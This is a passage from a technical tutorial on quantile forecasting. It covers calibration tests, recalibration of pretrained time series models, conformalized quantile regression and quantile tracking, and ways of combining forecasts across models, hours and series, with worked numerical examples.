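HAR has the lowest loss but the worst calibration. A standard calibration test rejected HAR (p = 0.003) and GARCH (p = 0.006) but not historical simulation (p = 0.321), even though historical simulation reacts slowly when a crisis begins. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that bank regulation relies on such tests and so could favour the least informative model. A bank would do better to keep HAR and recalibrate it, because recalibration can reduce the errors in the first column but cannot make a model more informative.

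Forecasts can be recalibrated with a straight line fitted by quantile regression instead of with isotonic regression, which tends to overfit and so inflates the estimate of miscalibration. Using a line also makes it possible to test whether two models differ in one component of their loss. The difference between the HAR and GARCH losses is not statistically significant.

### Calibration of pretrained models

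*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a study from November 2026, applied these ideas to 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. It measured coverage at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 in three increasingly strict ways:

- Pooled error. For each level, take the share of all outcomes, at every horizon together, that fell at or below the forecast. The error is the distance between this share and the level, averaged over the nine levels.
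- Per-horizon error. Do the same at each horizon separately, then average over the horizons.
- Forecast-conditioned error. At each horizon, also estimate the coverage separately for low and high forecasts, and average the distances from the level over all forecasts.

Each step stops some errors from cancelling. If a 0.9 quantile covers 96% of outcomes one day ahead and 84% seven days ahead, the pooled error is zero and the per-horizon error is 6 percentage points. The pooled error is never larger than the other two, because the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values.

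The table gives the errors in percentage points for seven of the models, averaged over the 55 configurations.

| Model | Pooled | Per-horizon | Forecast-conditioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Moirai-MoE-Base | 5.3 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
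| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Sundial's 80% intervals held only 40% of outcomes. Apart from Sundial and Chronos-T5, the models are close together on the strictest measure.

Part of the forecast-conditioned error is noise, because grouping forecasts always produces some pattern by chance. To measure this noise, the study shuffled the hits and misses between series, which removes any real link between coverage and the size of the forecast. For Chronos-2, forecast-conditioned error exceeded per-horizon error by 3.1 points, or about 1.2 points after subtracting the noise. With fewer than 50 forecast windows, noise made up about two thirds of this gap across the models. With at least 50, the gap was statistically significant in 69% of model-dataset combinations.

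The estimate can also miss real errors. It assumes that coverage never falls as the forecast rises, so it would merge the shop's two kinds of day, with 100% and 80% coverage, into one group with 90% coverage and show no error. The reliability diagram shows this error because it compares forecast values with demand values, which rise together.

The study mostly found the opposite pattern in the models' forecasts, which were too extreme in both directions. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly air pollution had a pooled error of only 1.5 points. But when its 0.1 quantile was in the highest fifth for that horizon, 26% of outcomes fell below it, compared with 2% when it was in the lowest fifth. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted heavy congestion in Seattle, 29% of traffic speeds were above its 0.9 quantile instead of 10%. A traffic manager who acts on predicted congestion would mostly be using these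 poorly calibrated forecasts.

Calibration errors can also cancel across the day. Moirai-Small's hourly forecasts of Seattle speeds had an error of 0.8 points when pooled across hours, but coverage at single hours was off by up to 38 points.

### Relabelling the levels

The study then tested a correction that takes little compute. It leaves the model unchanged but changes which quantile the user reads. If the 0.9 quantile covered 82% of past outcomes and the 0.96 quantile covered 90%, the forecaster relabels the 0.96 quantile as the 0.9 quantile. Repeating this for all levels gives a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed ones, and the quantiles stay in order as long as the curve never falls.

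For example, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle covered 77% of later outcomes. Relabelling replaced the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles with the model's 0.021 and 0.975 quantiles, and coverage rose to 91%. Widening intervals this way requires the model to predict quantiles further out than the ones being replaced. If its highest level is 0.9, the corrected 0.9 quantile would depend on a tail formula.

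For the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows, the study fitted the curves on the earliest 20% of windows and tested them on the rest. Averaged over the models, the standard method (isotonic regression) cut the pooled error by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the forecast-conditioned error by 15%. Models with large pooled errors gained most. Sundial's pooled error fell by 58% and Chronos-Bolt-Base's by 12%. The per-horizon error improved in 62% of model-dataset combinations. Relabelling often didn't help, so a forecaster should test it on later data before using it.

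When the study drew the calibration windows at random instead of from the beginning, the pooled error fell by 67%. A real forecaster can't do this, because some of those windows are in the future. The gap between 67% and 37% suggests that calibration errors change over time and a correction fitted once goes out of date.

A single correction curve can't fix horizons that err in opposite directions, because it shifts coverage in the same direction at every horizon. In the earlier example, the 0.9 quantile covers 96% of outcomes one day ahead and 84% seven days ahead. Reading a higher quantile might raise these to 98% and 90%. This corrects day seven but increases the error on day one from 6 points to 8. The average absolute error falls from 6 points to 4, while the pooled error rises from 0 to 4. Reading a lower quantile would help day one but harm day seven.

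After any move upwards, day one still covers at least 6 points too many, and after any move downwards, day seven still covers at least 6 points too few. The average error over both horizons therefore can't fall below 3 points. The study generalises this argument to prove that the per-horizon error after relabelling is at least half of the original difference between the per-horizon and pooled errors.

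Relabelling raised the per-horizon error of Moirai-Small's Seattle forecasts from 10.5 to 11.7 points. The same reasoning applies to low and high forecasts at one horizon, since a single curve shifts both. In the air pollution example, relabelling barely changed the part of the error that depends on the forecast's value.

A separate curve for each horizon avoids the conflict, but each curve is based on far fewer outcomes. With 100 past forecasts of seven days each, a pooled curve uses 700 outcomes and a separate curve uses 100.

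### Conformalized quantile regression

Relabelling has no guarantee on new data. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that do, under one assumption about the data. They use past errors to decide how wide an interval should be. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, combined it with quantile forecasts. For an 80% interval, their method works as follows:

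1. Split the past days at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles on the training set, with any method.
3. For each calibration day, compute a score, the larger of (lower forecast − outcome) and (outcome − upper forecast).
4. With n calibration days, sort the scores and take the one in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. Subtract this number from the lower forecast and add it to the upper forecast of every new interval.

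The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, positive if the outcome fell outside and negative if it fell inside. With an interval from 42 to 68, a demand of 73 scores 5 and a demand of 48 scores −6.

Suppose the scores of nine calibration days, in ascending order, are −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Five of the nine outcomes were inside their interval (a score of 0 is on the boundary), so the original intervals were too narrow. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 5. The method widens every interval by 5 on each side, so the interval from 42 to 68 becomes 37 to 73. If the original intervals had been too wide, the eighth score would have been negative and the method would have narrowed them.

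The widened interval contains the new outcome with a probability of at least 80%, however bad the quantile model is and whatever distribution the data follow, as long as the data are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the days is equally likely. The new day's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. The interval contains the outcome if the new score is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine old ones, which happens when the new score ranks between first and eighth. This has a probability of 8/10, and ties only raise it.

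This proof also shows how many days the method needs. With nine scores, the highest coverage it can guarantee is 90%, which requires using the largest score. A 95% interval needs at least 19 scores.

The 80% coverage is an average over new days and over all the calibration sets the forecaster might have had. The coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. For continuous data, its standard deviation across sets is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration days and 1.3 points with 1,000.

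The guarantee also does not hold separately for each kind of day. Widening all intervals by the same amount could leave busy days with 70% coverage and quiet days with 90%. The guarantee doesn't ensure that outcomes outside the interval are split evenly between the two ends, either. Romano and colleagues offer a version that corrects the two ends separately and guarantees the coverage of each. With nine calibration days, this version corrects the 0.9 quantile by the ninth-smallest upper error, which is the largest, so the corrected quantile could be much too high if that day was unusual.

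An older conformal method builds a band of constant width around a forecast of the mean. Romano and colleagues compared it with conformally adjusted quantiles, using 90% intervals on simulated data whose spread changed with the input. Both methods covered about 91% of outcomes, but the average interval length was 2.91 for the constant band and 1.99 for the adjusted quantiles. The quantile model makes the width vary with the input, and the conformal step only corrects the overall size. The adjusted quantiles also tended to give shorter intervals than the alternatives across eleven real datasets.

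### Why time series break the guarantee

Days in a time series aren't exchangeable. If a shop's sales are growing, the newest day is likely to have the largest demand, and a model fitted on last spring's sales will forecast too low this December. The newest day's score is then more likely to rank ninth or tenth than first, and coverage drops below 80%. Seasons, price changes and runs of similar days have the same effect. Giving a quantile model the season or recent sales as inputs can remove part of the problem, but its errors still tend to come in runs.

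*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) measures the damage. Give each past day a weight, with the weights (including one for the new day) adding up to 1 and no past day weighing more than the new one. The loss of coverage is then at most

sum over past days i of (weight of day i) × (change in the distribution of the data when day i and the new day swap places)

The change is measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is zero for exchangeable data, so the original guarantee holds. For a growing shop, it is large for old days and small for recent ones, so giving old days less weight reduces the loss of coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends heavier weights on recent data for this reason.

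Suppose the last three of the nine calibration days had the scores 3, 5 and 9, and the forecaster counts these days and the new day double. The total weight is 6 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 14, and 80% of that is 11.2. Adding up the weights from the lowest score gives a running total of 6 at the score of 2, 8 at 3, 10 at 5 and 12 at 9. The running total first passes 11.2 at the score of 9, so the correction rises from 5 to 9.

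Weighting helps most when the data change slowly. After a sudden change, all past days are a poor guide. A forecaster also can't calculate the bound in practice, because that would require knowing how the distribution is changing.

### Correcting after each outcome

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced another approach, which makes no assumption about the data and adjusts the level of the interval after every outcome. If too many outcomes have fallen outside an 80% interval, the method uses an 85% interval instead. After a long run of misses, the level can pass 100%, and the interval becomes infinitely wide.

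Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid this by adjusting the forecast value itself, a method they call quantile tracking. For a single quantile forecast, add a correction that starts at zero and changes after each outcome:

if the outcome was above the forecast, raise the correction by η · τ

if the outcome was at or below it, lower the correction by η · (1 − τ)

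The step size η is in units of the outcome. These are the same pushes that the pinball loss gives during training, applied one day at a time. With τ = 0.9, a step size of 2 and a model that forecasts 68 every day, the correction works like this:

| Day | Issued forecast | Demand | Change in the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68.0 | 72 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 66 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 75 | +1.8 |
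| 4 | 71.4 | 70 | −0.2 |

As in training, one miss cancels nine hits, and the correction always equals η times the number of misses in excess of the expected 10%. If the model's own errors never exceed 20 units, any correction above 20 covers every outcome and therefore shrinks. With η = 2, the correction stays within 20 + 2 = 22 units, so the number of misses is always within 22/2 = 11 of the expected number. The error in coverage is therefore at most 11 percentage points after 100 days and 1.1 points after 1,000.

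This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even the worst one an opponent could choose, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the limit on the errors. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it is weaker than the guarantee for exchangeable data, because it applies only to the average over the whole stream. For example, all the misses could fall on Saturdays. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, without assumptions, only infinitely wide intervals can guarantee coverage for each single day.

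A large step size makes the forecast jump around, while a small one makes it slow to follow changes. The step size is usually set to a tenth of the largest recent error.

Quantile tracking only reacts to past misses. To anticipate future ones, Angelopoulos and colleagues add a second model that forecasts the errors of the first. They tested this method on forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, starting from the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used. In the winter wave of 2020/2021, the original 80% intervals missed 8 outcomes over 10 weeks, while the corrected intervals missed 3. Most states had their wave at about the same time, so the second model could learn from errors in other states. Gains this large require a first model with predictable errors, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge for a similar result on electricity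 demand in New South Wales.

### Tracking several levels without crossings

Running a separate tracker for each level can put the quantiles in the wrong order, because an outcome between two neighbouring quantiles moves them towards each other. Suppose the median forecast is 50, the 0.6 quantile is 52, the step size is 3 and the outcome is 51. The median is below the outcome, so it rises by 3 × 0.5 to 51.5. The 0.6 quantile is above the outcome, so it falls by 3 × 0.4 to 50.8, which is below the new median.

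Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, ran separate trackers on one-week-ahead forecasts of Covid-19 deaths from 15 teams for the 50 US states, with 23 quantile levels each. On average, at least one pair of quantiles crossed at 87% of time steps.

Sorting the quantiles before issuing them restores their order but can spoil their coverage. Each tracker counts hits and misses for its own unsorted value, so if crossings are frequent, its record no longer describes the forecasts users receive. Ding and colleagues prove that tracking quantiles separately and then applying sorting or isotonic projection does not guarantee the right long-run coverage.

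Their remedy, the multi-level quantile tracker, keeps a hidden correction for each level and issues an ordered version:

1. Add the hidden corrections to the model's quantiles. The results may be out of order.
2. Put them in order by isotonic projection and issue the result.
3. When the outcome arrives, check whether it was at or below each issued forecast.
4. Update the hidden corrections with the usual rule, based on these checks.

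In the example, the hidden values are 51.5 for the median and 50.8 for the 0.6 quantile, so the tracker issues their average, 51.15, for both. Suppose the next outcome is 55 and the model's own forecasts stay the same. Both issued forecasts were too low, so the hidden median rises by 1.5 to 53.0 and the hidden 0.6 quantile by 1.8 to 52.6. If the outcome had been 45, they would have fallen by 1.5 and 1.2, to 50.0 and 49.6. In both cases, the amount by which the hidden median exceeds the hidden 0.6 quantile shrinks from 0.7 to 0.4. When two levels have the same issued forecast, the outcome is always on the same side of both, and the rule then moves the higher level up relative to the lower one. The hidden values return to the right order after three steps.

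The tracker counts hits with the issued values but starts each update from the hidden ones, and both choices matter. Counting hits with the hidden values would give the faulty method above. If each update started from the issued values, the tracker would lose its record of past misses, and Ding and colleagues prove that this version can also fail.

The method's coverage provably approaches the right value at every level if the model's errors are bounded, but the proven rate is slow. With the 23 levels of the Covid-19 forecasts and errors of up to ten times the step size, the bound on the coverage error stays above 100% until about a million time steps, so it guarantees nothing for a series of 150 weeks. The evidence that the method works on short series comes from the experiments.

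A second result shows that, with a suitably small step size, the average pinball loss exceeds that of the original forecasts by at most an amount that shrinks over time. A larger step corrects coverage faster but weakens this limit on the loss. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues set the step to a tenth of the 90th percentile of recent errors, which favours coverage.

For forecasts several weeks ahead, the outcomes arrive late. A four-week-ahead forecast can be checked only after three more forecasts have gone out, so the tracker updates with the newest available outcome. The guarantee still holds, but with looser limits.

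On the Covid-19 data, with 68 to 152 weeks per team, the tracker reduced the average coverage error of all 15 teams at all four horizons, and most of the errors ended close to zero. The pinball loss changed little and often improved slightly. The loss is the more informative result, since the updates are designed to correct average coverage directly, and a method could have good average coverage even with poor forecasts.

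Ding and colleagues also corrected 2018 day-ahead forecasts for 264 wind and 226 solar sites in Texas, at 99 quantile levels. They ran a separate tracker for each of six hours of the day so that errors at different hours would not cancel out. The original wind forecasts were mostly too high, and the solar forecasts were too narrow. After correction, coverage was nearly perfect for both. The pinball loss never rose substantially at any site and fell clearly for most solar sites, where the original forecasts had been very badly calibrated.

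## Combining quantile forecasts across models, time steps and series

Recalibration corrects a single model's forecasts. Many forecasters also have to combine quantile forecasts, because they have several models for the same quantity or need a total over several hours or products.

### Averaging values or averaging probabilities

Suppose one model forecasts demand as a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and another as a normal distribution with mean 140 and the same standard deviation. There are two simple ways to combine them:

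quantile average: Q(τ) = ½ · Q₁(τ) + ½ · Q₂(τ)

probability average: F(y) = ½ · F₁(y) + ½ · F₂(y)

The quantile average (also known as Vincentization) averages the forecasts' values at a given quantile level. If two demand forecasts have 0.9 quantiles of 112.8 and 152.8, the combined 0.9 quantile is 132.8. The probability average (the linear pool) instead averages the probabilities that the forecasts assign to demand at or below a given value. For a demand of 120, these probabilities are 0.977 in one forecast and 0.023 in the other, so the combined probability is 0.5.

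| | Quantile average | Probability average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | one bell centred on 120 | two humps, near 100 and 140 |
| Mean | 120 | 120 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 22.4 |
| 80% interval | 107.2 to 132.8 | 91.6 to 148.4 |
| Chance of demand between 110 and 130 | 68% | 16% |

A draw from the probability average is a draw from one of the two models, picked at random. A draw from the quantile average is the mean of the two models' quantiles at one random level. The two averages differ because only the first keeps the disagreement between the models.

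Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the quantile average always has the same mean as the probability average and never a larger variance. The variance of the probability average is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, which in this example is 100 + 400 = 500. Fakoor and colleagues point out that the quantile average also preserves shape. If each model's quantile function is a centre plus a spread times one common curve, as for normal distributions, the average has that form too, with the same curve.

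### When each average does better

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing by what the disagreement means. If the models are noisy estimates of one distribution, their differences are sampling error and should cancel, which favours averaging quantiles. If each model describes a different possible future, the disagreement is real uncertainty, which favours averaging probabilities. The expected CRPS in the example shows what a wrong choice costs:

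| True distribution of demand | Quantile average | Probability average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centred on 120, standard deviation 10 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| One of the two models is exactly right | 15.4 | 12.8 |

When the individual models are already well calibrated, their probability average is too wide unless they all issue the same forecast. Suppose demand is 100 plus a temperature effect and a promotion effect, which are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. One model uses only temperature and the other only promotions. Both can be perfectly calibrated with a standard deviation of 10. The average of their centres has an error with a standard deviation of only 7.1, because it uses both inputs. The quantile average keeps the standard deviation of 10, so its 80% intervals contain 93% of outcomes. The probability average is even wider, with a standard deviation of about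 12 on a typical day.

Several methods correct the width. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) passes the averaged probabilities through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The forecaster fits the distribution's two parameters to past data. With both parameters at 2, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.104 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.896, so the old 60% interval becomes roughly an 80% interval. For quantile averages, *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) adds a constant and lets the weights sum to a number other than 1. In the first example, weights of 0.6 and a constant of −24 keep the centre at 120 and increase the standard deviation to 12.

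The extra width of the probability average helps when the individual models' forecasts are too narrow, which probably explains much of the conflict in the evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that, for economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average scored better both when the probability average was too wide and when it was too narrow. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which panels of experts judged uncertain quantities. The quantile average failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of them, while the equally weighted probability average failed in only 2. Experts tend to state ranges that are too narrow, and averaging their quantiles leaves them narrow.

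Results for electricity prices are mixed on whether it is better to average quantiles or probabilities, according to Taylor and Meng (2023) in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. They propose a compromise between the two methods. On a graph of the cumulative distribution functions, averaging quantiles means averaging the points where the curves cross a horizontal line, and averaging probabilities means doing the same along a vertical line. Taylor and Meng use slanted lines instead and choose the slant that scored best on past data.

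### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub merged forecasts from dozens of teams every week, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the combined forecasts in its official communications. Teams submitted 23 quantiles for weekly deaths and seven for weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead. This format made quantiles easier to average than probabilities, because averaging probabilities would have required a full distribution for each team, with assumptions about the values between the submitted quantiles and beyond the outermost ones.

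*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Hub first used the equally weighted mean of the teams' values at each quantile level. It switched to the median in July 2020 because teams occasionally submitted extreme forecasts, caused by software errors or faults in the reported data. After Ohio added a backlog of old deaths to its figures in February 2021, forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude. If five teams give 0.9 quantiles of 300, 320, 340, 360 and 9,000 deaths, the mean is 2,064 and the median is 340.

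The median also avoids the choice between combining quantiles and combining probabilities. Taylor and Meng prove that, with an odd number of forecasts, the median gives the same distribution whether it is taken over the values, over the probabilities or along a slanted line. The combined quantiles also can't cross if each forecast's quantiles are in order.

Some teams went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, which made it harder to set weights based on past accuracy. Teams also skipped some weeks and places, so Ray and colleagues compared each pair of teams only on the forecasts that both had submitted. For each pair, they divided one team's average weighted interval score by the other's, and then took the geometric mean of each team's ratios.

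They conclude that the unweighted median is a good choice when forecasts are sometimes wild and the ranking of teams keeps changing, and that weights can help when some teams consistently perform well. The Hub therefore adopted a weighted combination for deaths in November 2021, but not for cases.

Taylor and Meng later tested more methods on the Hub's forecasts of deaths for the whole country, the 50 states and Washington, D.C., over 74 weeks. The scores are weighted interval scores, in deaths. The last column gives the average improvement across all 52 series over the plain probability average.

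| Method | US total | 17 states with most deaths | Improvement, all series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability average | 949 | 69.2 | 0% |
| Quantile average | 897 | 80.1 | −5.0% |
| Slanted average | 903 | 68.5 | 0.8% |
| Median | 914 | 68.1 | 1.9% |
| Probability average, weighted | 885 | 67.1 | 2.0% |
| Quantile average, weighted | 834 | 75.2 | −1.0% |
| Probability average, trimmed | 896 | 67.0 | 2.8% |

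The quantile average was better for the national total, though that result comes from a single series, and worse for the states. Both averages have the same mean, so the difference comes from width and shape. The trimmed version leaves out the forecasts with the highest and lowest means before averaging, and the best share to leave out is chosen using past data. Like the median, it limits the effect of outliers.

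The weights improved both kinds of average, but the test probably overstates their benefit. Taylor and Meng computed past accuracy from death counts as recorded in January 2022, after many revisions. Ray and colleagues warn that weights based on revised data can have a substantial advantage over weights based on the data available at the time.

Influenza forecasts more clearly favoured combining probabilities. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, combined forecasts of weekly US hospital admissions from 42 models over the 2021–2022 and 2022–2023 seasons. The baseline was the FluSight challenge's simple reference model.

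| Method | Improvement in weighted interval score over the baseline | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability average | 27% | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 20% | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 16% | 46% | 78% |
| Best single model | 32% | 40% | 85% |

The 2022–2023 season had an unusually large peak that many models missed, and the wide probability average handled it best. In the milder season before, the median and mean of the quantiles were more robust. The best single model beat every combination, but nobody could have known in advance which of the 42 models that would be.

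### Quantile regression averaging

Many organisations have several point forecasts and no quantiles at all. Quantile regression averaging turns them into quantile forecasts by using the point forecasts as the inputs of a quantile regression. With two point forecasts m₁ and m₂, it fits for each level

Q(τ) = a(τ) + b₁(τ) · m₁ + b₂(τ) · m₂

by minimising the pinball loss over past days. Suppose the fitted formulas are −6 + 0.5 · m₁ + 0.4 · m₂ at level 0.1 and 3 + 0.5 · m₁ + 0.7 · m₂ at level 0.9. Point forecasts of 50 and 60 then give an 80% interval from 43 to 70. Point forecasts of 100 and 120 give 92 to 137, so the interval widens as demand grows.

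The same regression can combine quantile forecasts, with each model's 0.9 quantile as an input for the combined 0.9 quantile. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) traces this idea to a 1998 paper by Taylor and Bunn. The weights don't have to sum to 1. In the example of temperature and promotions, no average of the two forecasts gives the right demand, but the regression would get it exactly right with a constant of −100 and a weight of 1 on each model's median.

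The method has several weaknesses:

- Point forecasts of the same quantity tend to be very similar, so the data say little about how to divide the weight between them, and the coefficients can swing widely from one fit to the next.
- The formula is linear, so with equal coefficients it gives the same interval for forecasts of 50 and 60 as for two forecasts of 55. To widen the interval when the models disagree, the forecaster has to add the size of the disagreement as another input.
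- The point forecasts must be ones that the models issued before the outcome. A model's fit to its own training data is too accurate, and intervals based on it are too narrow.
- The forecaster fits each level separately, so the quantiles can cross.

### Weights that vary by level

One model may be better in the middle of the distribution and another in the tails. CRPS learning gives each model a separate weight at each quantile level and updates the weights after every outcome. The basic rule is

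new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η · pinball loss at that level)

where η sets how fast the weights react. Suppose two models have equal weights at level 0.9 and losses of 1 and 3 on the latest day. With η = 0.5, the factors are 0.61 and 0.22, so the weights move to 0.73 and 0.27.

Berrisch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, use a refined version that sets η automatically, smooths the weights across neighbouring levels and hours, and gradually discounts old losses. They combined eight neural networks' forecasts of German electricity prices for each hour of the next day, at 99 quantile levels, and tested the result on 554 days. Their CRPS omits the usual factor of 2, which doesn't affect the comparison.

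| Forecast | CRPS |
| --- | --- |
| Best single network | 1.374 |
| Yesterday's best network at each level and hour | 1.375 |
| Equal weights | 1.295 |
| Separate weights, no smoothing or forgetting | 1.294 |
| Separate weights with smoothing and forgetting | 1.2845 |

Equal weights gave most of the gain, improving on the best network by 5.7%. Learned weights added a statistically significant 0.8%, most of it from forgetting. The learned weights shifted around the time of the first Covid-19 restrictions in Germany, when electricity use changed. Berrisch and Ziel also mention a trading study in which better CRPS from such weights did not fully turn into higher profits.

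Weights that differ between levels can make quantiles cross. Suppose one model gives 50 at level 0.5 and 52 at level 0.6, and another gives 40 and 41. If the weights favour the first model at 0.5 and the second at 0.6, the combined quantile can be lower at 0.6 than at 0.5. Without smoothing, all 554 days had a crossing in at least one hour, compared with 67 days under the best settings. Berrisch and Ziel sort the quantiles to remove the remaining crossings.

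### Why quantiles don't add up

Adding the quantiles of separate hours or products generally doesn't give the same quantile of their total. Suppose demand in each of two hours is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Each hour's 0.9 quantile is 112.8, and the two add up to 225.6. If the hours are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √200 = 14.1, and its 0.9 quantile is 218.1. The total has a 96.5% probability of being at or below 225.6, because the two hours are seldom both high.

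The 0.9 quantile of the total depends on the correlation between the hours, which the separate forecasts don't contain:

| Correlation | 0.9 quantile of the total |
| --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 212.8 |
| 0 | 218.1 |
| 0.5 | 222.2 |
| 1 | 225.6 |

Adding quantiles is correct only in the last row, where both hours always fall at the same quantile level. The same table applies to two products or two regions. Sales of two products can be negatively correlated when customers buy one instead of the other.

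The error from adding quantiles grows with the number of parts. For 24 independent hours with a total mean of 2,400, the hourly 0.9 quantiles add up to 2,708, while the total's 0.9 quantile is 2,463. A grid operator who used the sum would hold about five times the necessary margin above the mean.

Adding quantiles can also underestimate the quantile of the total. Suppose a generator has an 8% chance of losing 100 megawatt-hours in each of two independent hours. The 0.9 quantile of the loss is zero in each hour, so the two quantiles sum to zero. But the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%, so the 0.9 quantile of the total loss is 100 megawatt-hours.

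If the user needs only the total, the simplest remedy is to sum the past outcomes and forecast the total as its own series. This doesn't help with questions about the order of events.

### The chance of a long shortage

Suppose the wind forecast for each of the next eight hours gives a 10% chance that output will be too low to meet demand. A battery can cover a few hours but not all eight. The hourly quantiles are compatible with very different risks:

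| How the hours depend on each other | At least one hour short | All eight hours short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 57% | 1 in 100 million |
| A shortage lasts into the next hour with probability 0.8 | 23% | 2.1% |
| All eight are short or none is | 10% | 10% |

The hourly quantiles are the same in every row, so no calculation from them can distinguish the rows. With simulated paths, the user can count how often the shortage lasts all eight hours.

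Simulated paths also make it easy to combine models. Shandross and colleagues point out that pooling the paths from all models is the same as averaging the models' probabilities. Each path stays whole, so the combination preserves the dependence between hours.

### Copulas

A forecaster who already has good hourly quantiles can keep them and add the dependence separately. Sklar's theorem, which Berrisch and Ziel use to justify combining hourly forecasts one at a time, states that any joint distribution splits into the distributions of the individual quantities and a copula, which describes how their levels move together. The most common choice is the Gaussian copula:

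1. For each past day and hour, find the level at which the outcome fell in that hour's forecast. An outcome equal to the 0.84 quantile has level 0.84.
2. Convert each level to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. Level 0.84 becomes 1.0.
3. Estimate the correlations of these values between hours.
4. For a new day, draw random normal values with these correlations, convert them back to levels, and read the forecast quantile at each level.

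Suppose two neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.8, and a draw gives 1.0 and 0.6. The corresponding quantile levels are 0.84 and 0.73. If both forecasts are normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, this path has demands of 110 and 106. Repeating this with new draws a thousand times gives a thousand paths.

The last step needs a quantile at any level, so the forecaster needs a learned quantile function or has to interpolate between the forecast quantiles and add tails. The hourly forecasts should also be calibrated, because miscalibration distorts the levels in the first step. The 24 hours of a day have 276 pairwise correlations, and 100 past days are few for estimating them all. Far enough into the tails, the Gaussian copula also treats extremes in successive hours as nearly independent, so it can understate the risk of a long, severe shortage.

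### Reordering by past patterns

A simpler method avoids estimating correlations and borrows the order of values from past days. Weather forecasters call it the Schaake shuffle. Take as many equally spaced quantiles for each hour as there are past days, and give each past day the quantile that matches its rank in that hour. Here are three past days of wind output and three forecast quantiles per hour:

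| | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past day A | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| Past day B | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| Past day C | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Forecast quantiles | 90, 100, 110 | 95, 105, 120 | 80, 100, 115 |
| New path from A | 90 | 95 | 115 |
| New path from B | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| New path from C | 100 | 105 | 80 |

Day A had the lowest output at 9:00 and 10:00 and the highest at 11:00, so its path takes the lowest, lowest and highest forecast quantiles. The quantiles in each hour stay the same, so reordering doesn't change the calibration of any single hour. The paths can only follow patterns that occurred on the chosen days, and producing many paths requires many past days. Past days with similar weather work better than random ones. A related method, ensemble copula coupling, takes the ranks from the weather model's simulations for the day being forecast.

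### Multivariate quantile functions

A network can also learn the whole path directly. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends the level-input network from one level to a list of levels, one per time step. The network takes the history and this list and returns a complete path, so drawing a new random list produces a new path.

Lists of levels have no single natural order, so Kan and colleagues replace the usual rule against crossing with a condition on pairs of lists. The difference in level at each step times the difference in forecast at that step, summed over all steps, must not be negative. The gradient of any convex (bowl-shaped) function meets this condition, so their forecast is the gradient of a network that is convex in the levels. They train it with the energy score or by maximising the likelihood.

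They compared the new network with two earlier designs: DeepAR, which simulates one step at a time, and MQCNN, which is related to the 2017 multi-horizon quantile network and treats the steps as independent. To test how well the models capture dependence between steps, they computed the CRPS of the total over the whole horizon. The figures are averages of three training runs, with the new network trained on the energy score.

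| Data set | MQCNN | DeepAR | Multivariate quantile function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity use | 2,324 | 3,060 | 1,724 |
| Road traffic | 0.419 | 0.108 | 0.095 |
| M4 daily | 3,090 | 3,186 | 1,752 |
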